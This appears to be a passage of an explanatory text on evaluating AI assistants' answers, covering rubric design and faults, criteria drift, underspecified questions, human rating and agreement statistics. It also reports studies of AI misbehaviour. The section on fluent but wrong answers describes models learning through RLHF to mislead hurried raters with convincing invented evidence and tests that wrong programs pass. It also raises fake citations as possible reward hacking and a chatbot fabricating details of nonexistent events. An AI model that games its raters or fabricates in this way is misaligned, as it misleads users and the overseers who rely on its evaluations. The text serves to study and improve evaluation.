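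Criteria can also be general or specific to a question. The AFAS requirements are general, so they apply to questions nobody has foreseen. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate checklist of one to five items for each question. For a photograph of a worm-like sea creature, one item is whether the answer gives the species' correct name. Once somebody has found out the name, a rater can apply this item without knowing any marine biology.

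A rubric also needs a rule for combining the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for faults. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that apply to it, divided by the sum of the positive weights. An evaluator can also make some criteria decisive, so that an answer failing any of them fails overall. The constructed rubric below uses both methods for the leave question.

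| Criterion | Requirement | Points | Score for the example reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers about parental leave | Relatedness | 3, decisive | 0 |
| 2. Tells the employee that this leave does not carry over | Truthfulness | 3, decisive | 0 |
| 3. Gives no limit or date that contradicts the current policy | Truthfulness | 2, decisive | 2 |
| 4. Names the type of leave it covers | Completeness | 1 | 0 |
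| 5. Uses plain words and at most three sentences | Style | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 3, fail |

The example reply fails under either rule. The rules differ on a reply such as "No, you can't carry over parental leave, but you can keep ten days of annual leave until 31 March," which loses only the two points for criterion 3. If the company passed everything with at least 7 points, this reply would pass even though it doubles the annual leave limit, but it fails under the rule with a decisive criterion.

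Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure this weakness as the largest share of the points an answer can earn while failing exactly one essential criterion. When all weights are positive, that share is 1 minus the share assigned to the essential criterion with the lowest weight. If criteria 1 to 3 are essential, the figure for the leave rubric is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The average across 60 rubrics written by human experts was 95%. An answer can therefore score very high despite a serious error, especially when the rubric has many criteria.

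A total score can also hide which criteria account for a difference. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers score 6 student essays and 24 essays by language models on 16 criteria totaling 100 points. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher, but 8.19 of those points came from spelling conventions and a suitable register. Someone interested in the quality of the arguments would need the scores for the individual criteria.

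### How rubrics fail

Aich and colleagues identified nine ways rubrics fail, using 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The examples here were written for the leave question.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The reply is clear", with no account of what counts as clear |
| Ungrounded verification | "The dates are right", with no policy for the rater to consult |
| Bundled criteria | Ten points for being "accurate, complete and polite" |
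| Missing criteria | No item about the type of leave |
| Rigidity | The reply must contain the phrase "not transferable" |
| Redundancy | Separate points for "clear wording" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackability | A point for every policy clause quoted, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | "Says that the employee may carry over five days" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for politeness and one for the right type of leave |

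Someone who had seen only the employee's last message could easily write the misaligned item. If the rubric's other two items covered the limit and the deadline, every rater who followed it would agree on giving the wrong reply full marks.

To test whether such faults can be recognised, Aich and colleagues made 720 corrupted versions of the 60 expert rubrics. For eight of the faults, a program or a language model deleted, merged, duplicated or rewrote some of the criteria. The researchers tested miscalibrated weighting separately. They then computed 17 measures for each rubric, such as how many members of a panel considered each criterion essential. On the 480 versions with half their criteria corrupted, a simple classifier identified the fault from changes in these measures 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, when asked to name the fault directly, was right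 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw one rubric at a time and also had to recognise undamaged ones. An evaluator with a new rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with, so the classifier's 75.0% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

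Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of the 48 expert rubrics they could score for this gave more weight to criteria that were less essential, as judged by a panel of five expert roles played by a language model. This shows that the experts and the model ranked the criteria differently, but not which of them was right.

### Criteria that change during rating

Some faults in a rubric appear only when people apply it to real answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners as they developed criteria for a language model's outputs. Most kept the task the researchers provided, in which the model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to rate the outputs, but the rating led them to change those criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift.

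Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. One participant remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants at first failed any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another two shared a criterion against hashtags but found that they meant different things by it. Given "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike, while the other wanted it to drop only the hashtag symbol.

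The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault fills a gap in the rubric. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model often falls short is harder to justify, since it may lower the standard to suit the system under test.

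Evaluators can use the first kind of change and limit the second by revising the rubric on a trial batch. They then rerate the whole batch with the final wording and freeze that wording before rating the answers whose results they will report. If a serious new fault turns up later, they can add a criterion, but they must apply it to every answer, including those already rated.

Comparing answers can also suggest new criteria, but somebody has to check that they are right. Rezaei and colleagues describe a rubric for the question of how to test for carbon dioxide. Its only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the researchers treat this as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the addition would reward a false statement.

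### Rubrics written by models

Language models can draft rubrics quickly, and eight of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study found that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But models miss many of the criteria that experts write. In *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model's criteria covered 41% to 57% of those experts had written for the same questions, depending on the method and on which model judged the match. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method recovered 53.8%, probably because it started from high-level criteria that people had selected. Models may write criteria that fit the general aim of a question but omit details that experts consider important, as *RubricRAG* (2026) found with criteria based on clinical knowledge.

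A rubric that omits a key requirement can reverse the verdict. In one case from *RubricBench*, a user requested software with a set of features that could not all feasibly be built. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge this. The model-written rubric instead listed implementation details, such as particular software libraries. Under the model's rubric, an answer that misleadingly appeared complete passed, while one that acknowledged its limits and supplied working code failed.

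Qian and colleagues also tested ways to improve such criteria. Telling the model to write valid criteria that separate good answers from bad ones raised accuracy in choosing the better of two answers only from 48.1% to 48.4%. Discarding invalid criteria and then testing the rest on sample answers raised it to 49.9%. When they selected criteria only by how well they performed on the sample answers, 17.8% of those selected did not fit the task. In a separate test, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% across different ways of weighting and combining the criteria. Evaluators who want to rank answers therefore have more to gain from finding missing criteria than from adjusting weights, though a single weight can still change a pass-or-fail verdict.

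### Questions with several reasonable readings

To apply the criterion "answers about parental leave", the evaluator must know what the employee meant. In the running example, the earlier messages make this clear, but many test questions come without context. A classifier described in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classified between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in several widely used test sets as underspecified, meaning that the wording alone does not determine a single interpretation.

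The question in the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* has the stored answer "Manchester City", and a model that answered "Leicester City" received no credit. But "Leicester City" may have been the better answer, because the Championship is English football's second tier, where Leicester has played recently and Manchester City has not played for more than twenty years. The paper reports that a model gave the stored answer after the question was rewritten to ask which Premier League club had the highest revenue. The rewrite made the question clear, but it also changed which league the question was about.

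One way to handle an underspecified question is to add the missing information so that it has a single reading. This makes answers easier to rate, but it changes what the test measures. Choi and colleagues rewrote 653 questions that people had posted online with photographs, and scores rose by 8 to 22 points across six models. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%. The rewrites also described some of what the photographs showed, for example by naming the video game in a picture, so part of the gain may come from the model having less to recognise. The score on the original questions remains the better guide to how well the model would serve the people who asked them.

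Added context can also change which assistant appears better. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) took 1,881 underspecified questions from five collections and used language models to generate context for them, in the form of follow-up questions with plausible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. People and judge models then compared pairs of answers with and without this context. The table gives the share of comparisons that two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, each won; the rest were ties.

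| Who received the context | People: GPT-4o / Gemini | Judge models: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2% / 48.8% | 39.1% / 53.0% |
| Evaluators only | 40.9% / 50.5% | 53.7% / 46.0% |
| Evaluators and assistants | 52.8% / 33.0% | 68.1% / 31.8% |

The assistants wrote their answers without context in the first two rows, so only the evaluators' information changed between those rows. This reversed the judge models' preference but not the people's. People preferred GPT-4o only when the assistants also had the context, which suggests GPT-4o made better use of it. The human figures come from 100 questions per row, and the contexts were invented, so neither ranking shows which model would have suited the original users. Underspecified questions also cause some of the disagreement between raters, and adding context reduced that disagreement.

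Another option is to accept several readings. Suppose an employee opens a conversation with "Can I carry my leave over?" A rubric could accept "You can carry over up to five days of annual leave until 31 March, but no parental leave." It could also accept an answer about annual leave alone if it names the type of leave, which the original reply does not. The evaluator has to list the acceptable readings in advance, or each rater will make their own list.

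The remaining option is to require a clarifying question. This suits questions whose possible readings need different answers and are too numerous to cover briefly. "How much notice do I have to give?" could concern annual leave, parental leave or resignation. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) found that leading models of the time tended to answer such questions directly or hedge instead of asking. Developers have no reason to change this if the rubric ignores clarifying questions. But if it always rewards them, an assistant would get credit for asking the expectant employee which leave the question was about, even though the earlier messages had made that clear. The rubric therefore has to specify when a clarifying question is needed. The evaluator also has to supply the user's reply and rate the answer that follows, because an assistant can ask a good question and still give a wrong answer.

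## Collecting human judgements of answers

The simplest way to collect human judgements is to show people a reply and ask whether it makes sense. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google did this in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) to test Meena, a chatbot built to talk about any subject. They told crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to answer "no" if anything seemed off, including if the reply was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.

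On its own, this question favours vague replies. Adiwardana and Luong observed in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020) that "I don't know" is a sensible response to any question. To measure the effect, the researchers built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot of the time.

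The researchers therefore also asked whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is not specific, because it would suit dozens of other conversations. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. The final score averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies, giving GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%.

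Workers rated replies in two settings. In the fixed setting, every chatbot answered the same 1,477 openings of one to three turns, and five workers labelled each reply. In the free setting, people chatted with each bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. Meena scored 79% in free conversation and people scored 86%. Another chatbot, Cleverbot, scored 44% in the fixed setting and 56% in the free one. The researchers suspected that it could steer free conversations towards topics it handled well, and that greetings and goodbyes made up many of the turns.

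The Meena score measures how human-like a chatbot seems, which is only loosely related to correctness. The wrong reply about leave could pass both questions. A correct answer can also fail the second question. If the policy does not cover what the user asked, "I don't know" may be the best reply, but raters would count it as unspecific.

### Who rates and what they see

Crowd workers can tell whether small talk makes sense, but they may not know whether a medical answer is true, and agreement among them does not establish that it is. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of summaries in which crowd workers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings did not correlate.

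Raters also need shared instructions. Lee and colleagues had pairs of researchers write their own guidelines for rating chatbot replies. Two of the pairs followed a full training procedure:

1. Both members rated the same 50 replies independently.
2. If their agreement was too low, they discussed the differences for up to 30 minutes and rated the same replies again in a new order.
3. Once they agreed well enough, they moved on to 50 new replies.

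Both pairs reached the target, but raters agreed less with members of the other pair than with their own partners. Training had made partners more consistent partly by giving each pair its own conventions. Evaluators should therefore publish their instructions with their results, so that others can see which conventions the raters followed.

Ratings depend as much on what raters see as on who they are. The employee knows which leave the question was about but not what the policy allows, while a personnel officer knows the policy but has to work out the employee's meaning from the transcript. An evaluator can therefore show the officer the whole conversation and the current policy, and ask the employee afterwards what the question meant.

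Evaluators must also choose between fixed transcripts and live conversations. Fixed transcripts give every assistant the same input, so differences in score come from the replies. Live conversations show what happens after an assistant makes a mistake, but each assistant faces different questions, as Cleverbot's two scores illustrate.

### Labels, scales and comparisons

Yes-or-no labels are quick and give a percentage of correct answers directly, but they don't suit partly correct answers. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, ask how a rater should label an answer with three citations, one of which is off topic. They began with a five-point scale for each criterion, from "never" to "always". By their third round they had switched to yes-or-no questions with room for comments, because rating many criteria on a scale had proved slow and tiring.

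Fine distinctions on a rating scale may also add little. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of medical answers on a five-point scale, then merged them into three points because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but no useful information.

A rater can instead compare two answers and choose the better one. This avoids deciding how good a "4" must be, and it can reveal small differences. But choosing the better answer does not show that either is correct. A rater would reasonably prefer the example reply to one that offered fifty days of carry-over, although both are wrong for an employee asking about parental leave.

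### Whole answers or single sentences

Long answers often mix true and false statements, so evaluators may ask raters to judge smaller parts. Bologna and colleagues tested this on 100 questions that patients had asked through a health app. Each question had three answers, one from a physician and two from language models (GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B). Six other physicians rated the answers, with three assigned to each. They rated each answer as a whole and also rated up to six randomly chosen sentences from it, one at a time.

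The table gives the physicians' agreement on a scale that corrects for agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, the researchers combined the sentence ratings into a verdict on the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect, and as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Verdict from sentences |
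|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with current medical knowledge | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Addresses the patient's question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Raters can check a factual sentence largely on its own, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Missing risks are even harder to identify, because raters have to think of what the answer should have mentioned. Agreement on correctness was also high partly because physicians considered nearly all the sentences correct, which left little room for disagreement.

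Whether physicians rated whole answers or single sentences also changed which answers looked best. When they rated whole answers for correctness, the physician-written ones scored 0.78, GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. When they rated each sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. That is plausible, but raters may also have marked whole answers down for omissions, which are not visible when reading one sentence at a time.

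Rating a whole answer took about four minutes, and rating six sentences took nearly eight. Rating three sentences took about as long as rating a whole answer, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with those from all six. Some of that correlation was inevitable, since the three sentences were among the six. Sampling sentences works better for estimating a system's average score than for checking individual answers. If one of the six sentences is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

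For the leave assistant, raters could judge each factual statement against the policy, and then judge the whole reply for relatedness and completeness.

### Expert preferences between long reports

Deep-research systems are assistants that search the literature and write long reports with citations. In ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for such reports on computer science questions, a judge model scores each report on coverage of the necessary points, relevance, and two measures of how well the citations support the claims. Developers of similar benchmarks often validate them by checking that the scores match experts' overall preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested what this check can establish.

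Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, judged reports from six systems. For each of 200 questions, two of the experts independently read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes to judge. The researchers converted the medals into 600 comparisons between pairs of reports.

The experts agreed on 55.0% of the comparisons. Each comparison had three possible outcomes, so agreement by chance would be about a third if all were equally likely. The 55.0% figure counts cases where one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues state that giving these cases half credit raises the figure to 82.9%, but half credit for every disagreement could raise it only to 77.5%, so the higher figure must come from a different calculation. Agreement was 73.1% when the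 experts compared a strong system with a weak one, but 55.3% when they compared the two best.

Preferences were more useful for ranking systems than for judging single reports. Hwang and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the benchmark's order and the experts' order was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Where the two experts agreed, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.36. Errors that go in different directions can cancel out when averaged over many reports, but not in a single comparison.

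With only six systems, however, a single system can change the result greatly. The benchmark ranked a system called Elicit second, while the experts ranked it fifth. Removing Elicit raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.40 to 0.70. Averaging does not remove this kind of disagreement, because it recurs whenever the same system appears.

Overall preferences also gave little information about particular qualities. In another part of the study, four experts chose questions near their own field and rated each quality separately before giving their overall preferences. The winner by the benchmark's coverage score matched the experts' overall preference in 25.0% of comparisons and their explicit ratings of coverage in 58.3%. Evaluators who want to know whether answers are complete therefore have to ask annotators about completeness specifically. The more detailed procedure took 90 minutes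 for each set of three reports.

Finally, all five experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately and rated the reports that answered them. Agreement between the benchmark's overall score and their preferences fell from 65.0% to 57.3%, although deeper expertise might be expected to raise it. Agreement on relevance rose from 43.3% to 54.7%. These figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, and the questions and one of the systems had also changed, so the results are weak evidence about expertise by themselves.

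Hwang and colleagues got better evidence from a follow-up, in which they showed the experts 151 passages that the experts and the judge model had rated differently for relevance. The experts stood by their own verdict equally often on questions they had written and on questions merely near their field. But they were more likely to adopt the model's verdict on the questions near their field, where they had less expertise, and more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written. The experts also did not share a single standard. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on citation support.

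### How raters accept fluent but wrong answers

Even attentive raters can mistake an answer that looks thorough for a correct one. Oliveira and colleagues had three communication researchers rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. The raters tended to favour long, well-structured answers with many references, even when the references were unreliable or irrelevant. One criticised a clear and complete answer for being too brief. In response to a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, but Gemini's answer was not proportionately better.

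The evaluators also confused the criteria with one another, for example by treating a lack of depth as a lack of correctness. Their relevance scores for one travel plan included the lowest, middle and highest on the scale.

In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit on AI and democracy and cited credible references about other matters as support. When asked about changes in an invented UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly replied that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this speculation. The study had only three evaluators and did not compare short and long versions of the same content, so it cannot measure how often length misleads people. But it documents errors that educated readers missed even though they knew they were evaluating chatbots.

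References are particularly easy to mistake for evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the only way to tell an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced is to check the references, which takes a lot of work.

Training a model on people's approval could make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model predicts will be rated highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

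They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes each. The raters could consult the text or run the program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether the model produced an output before or after the training.

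The researchers trained the reading model once on predicted general preferences between chatbot answers and once on predicted ratings of answers to this type of question. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests similar to the checks people made. False acceptances in the table are wrong outputs that raters judged correct, counted on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

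| Task and training signal | Change in approval | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters were still careful, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after the training. But the invented evidence in the trained reading model's answers was more convincing, and the answers contained fewer contradictions. Wrong programs written after the training could pass every test a rater wrote, whereas those written before it usually failed the first one.

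Raters who accept wrong answers can make an assistant appear more accurate than it is. Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are correct, and raters accept 95% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. They approve 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45, or 85% of all answers. If they begin to accept 70% of the wrong ones, approval rises to 90% even though the assistant's accuracy has not changed.

Later work casts doubt on the cause of Wen and colleagues' result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the texts in the reading task had been cut short during training. They estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model was not given the text, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

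Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but supplied the full text, used a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the training with task-specific ratings or repeat the study with human raters. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems had been cut off, which may have affected that task too.

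The original researchers defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many developers cut texts short, and that a reward model without the text resembles people who have no time to check a long source. Their measurements still show that hurried raters accept many well-argued wrong answers, but are poor evidence that training on approval has this effect when the models have the information they need.

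### Helping raters catch errors

Raters need sources they can use in the time available. Wen and colleagues' raters had the text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but only three minutes per answer, and they misjudged more than 40% of the original model's outputs. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit, and three to five of them worked on each question. The extra time and repeated checking probably both helped, though this comparison cannot separate their effects.

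Evaluators can save time by placing each claim beside the relevant excerpt. Hwang and colleagues gave 15 researchers 80 claims in this form. The researchers agreed with a judge model 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and they were stricter than the model in 85% of the disagreements. Someone still has to choose excerpts relevant to what the user meant to ask.

The expertise raters need depends on the question. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for detailed content, ideally rating answers to questions they wrote themselves. They think people with more general knowledge may better represent ordinary users. A company could ask a personnel officer whether a reply about leave is true and ask other employees whether they understand it.

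Blinding means hiding which system wrote an answer, so that raters cannot favour a name they trust. Wen et al., Hwang et al. and Oliveira et al. all blinded their raters, but none compared blinded with unblinded raters, so their studies do not show how much blinding helps. Oliveira et al.'s blinded raters still favoured long answers. Hwang et al. also put all reports into one format to hide each system's style. They suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse than intended, which may have contributed to its low rank.

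Evaluators can measure how well raters catch errors by planting known wrong answers. If raters accept 10 of 50 planted errors, their estimated false-acceptance rate is 20%. The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, testing raters on the original model's errors would have overstated how reliably they judged the trained model's programs. A company testing its leave assistant should therefore plant plausible replies about the wrong type of leave as well as obvious mistakes, such as an answer of fifty days.

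### How many answers to rate

A score from a sample of answers is only an estimate of the score on all the answers of that kind. Suppose raters judge 400 randomly chosen answers and find 360 correct, or 90%. If *p* is the proportion correct and *n* the number of answers, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/400) ≈ 0.029

The margin is about 3 points, so the range is roughly 87% to 93%. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers, or 1,600. Asking five people to rate each of the 400 answers makes the individual verdicts more reliable, but the sample size is still 400, not 2,000.

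Comparing two assistants takes a larger sample. If one scores 90% and the other 92%, each on a separate set of 400 answers, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The approximation fails when raters find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose they find none in 300 answers. If the true error rate were *e*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

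*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers is a shortcut that gives nearly the same bound.

Both calculations assume that the sample is random and that the raters' verdicts are right. If raters notice only 60% of the wrong answers, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. A larger sample does not correct for raters' mistakes or for questions that are easier than the ones employees ask.

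Measures of agreement between raters also have margins of error. Lee and colleagues estimated that the margin for kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.1 with 50 rated replies and 0.05 with 400.

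## Measuring agreement and interpreting disagreement among raters

When two people rate the same answers, evaluators usually report how often they agree. The percentage alone can mislead, because raters agree on some answers by chance. If two raters each accepted 90% of answers at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

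κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. The table compares two constructed sets of 100 answers.

| | Mostly accepted | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "correct" | 80 | 43 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 5 | 42 |
| Only the first says "correct" | 8 | 8 |
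| Only the second says "correct" | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly accepted set, one rater accepts 88 answers and the other accepts 87. Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812)/(1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. In the mixed set, they accept 51 and 50, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

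This gap need not mean one pair of raters is better than the other. Suppose two raters each reach the right verdict 92% of the time, whether the answer is correct or incorrect, and make their mistakes independently. They agree about 85% of the time on any set of answers, but their kappa is about 0.71 if half the answers are correct and about 0.31 if 95% are.

The low figure still reflects a real problem. In the mostly accepted set, both raters rejected only 5 of the 20 answers that at least one of them rejected. In the mixed set, both rejected 42 of 57. Someone looking for an assistant's errors therefore has good reason to doubt one rater's "incorrect" verdict in the mostly accepted set, even though raw agreement is 85% in both sets.

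Chance also inflates raw agreement in real ratings. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge five models' answers to 200 medical questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was 0.618 for the smaller model and 0.656 for the larger. The smaller model was usually wrong, so two physicians would often have rejected the same answer by chance. The two kappas are too close to rank, but correcting for chance removes the smaller model's six-point lead in raw agreement.

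Philipp and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa, 2*p*ₒ − 1, which ignores the mix of verdicts. It only rescales raw agreement, so it would be 0.70 for both constructed sets. A better safeguard is to report raw agreement beside ordinary kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, and to publish the four counts.

Neither figure shows that the raters are right. Two raters who saw only the employee's last message would probably both accept the reply about annual leave. If they accepted every other answer too, raw agreement would be 100% and kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. No particular value of kappa is enough to establish that a set of ratings is valid. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), on diagnosing students' mistakes in mathematics, uses 0.70 as a benchmark but not as a universal threshold for validity.

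### Agreement on correctness in recent studies

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close on a scale, and Fleiss' kappa covers three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a close parallel to the leave assistant, a university chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. On groundedness, they agreed unanimously on 35 of the 39 answers they could score, and alpha was 0.89. On correctness, they agreed unanimously on only 24 of the 43, and alpha was 0.69. Fleiss' kappa for the same correctness scores was lower, at 0.52, because it treats a 1 and a 2 as complete disagreement.

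Farinas and colleagues consider the agreement strong enough for the raters' consensus to serve as a stable reference. That judgment is easier to accept for groundedness than for correctness, where at least one rater disagreed on 19 answers. One rater was also slightly stricter, giving an average correctness score of 1.14, compared with 1.28 and 1.30 for the others.

Medical experts can disagree more than this. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, asked three experts to rate 59 answers to questions from pregnant women in India. Weighted kappa for correctness averaged 0.45 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 between pairs of experts. However, 78% of the experts' scores were within half a point of their colleagues' average on a three-point scale. The average score was 1.32, where 1 was best, so most ratings were near the good end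 and chance agreement was probably high. Each pair of experts rated only 18 to 39 of the same answers, so the range is imprecise. Kappa for the quality of communication averaged only 0.14.

Agreement also depends on the number of categories. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two raters who didn't know the experimental conditions judged an Italian model's answers. They agreed on 84% of yes-or-no verdicts, with a kappa of 0.68, but kappa fell to 0.54 on a five-level scale. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study also chose between "correct" and "incorrect", and agreed 84.1% of the time with an average kappa of 0.61. They could see a reference answer while rating, which may have made their verdicts more similar without making them more accurate.

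Raters do not always agree with themselves. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who saw the same question twice gave it the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Only five questions were repeated, so these figures are rough. Self-agreement limits how much agreement an evaluator can expect between people, because two raters whose lapses are independent cannot on average match each other more often than they match themselves.

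### Causes of disagreement

A low kappa does not identify what the raters disagreed about. Five causes are common, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Example from the leave assistant | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A rater reads "fifty days" as "five days" | The rater reverses the verdict on a second reading |
| A vague criterion | One rater thinks a "complete" answer must give the deadline, and another does not | Their reasons apply the same criterion differently |
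| An ambiguous question | One rater takes "my leave" as annual leave, another as parental leave | Their reasons name different types of leave |
| Missing knowledge | A rater has not heard that the limit fell from five days to three | The rater changes the verdict after reading the current policy |
| A difference of view | One personnel officer thinks the answer should mention unpaid leave, another thinks that goes beyond the question | The disagreement survives all these checks |

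*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. More context can often settle an ambiguous question, but a vague criterion has to be reworded. A new criterion can also end a disagreement that comes from raters' differing views, but only by adopting one side's standard.

Raters can agree about an answer even when the question is ambiguous. Jha and colleagues' experts rated only two answers as seriously incorrect, and both were replies to questions that left out necessary information. One gave reassurance that depended on the stage of pregnancy, which the user had not mentioned. If raters expect an assistant to notice such a gap, they can agree that an answer is bad without agreeing on what the user meant.

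Re-rating and written reasons work best together. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used both on 500 pairs of sentences. Annotators had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The procedure had two rounds:

1. Four annotators independently chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label.
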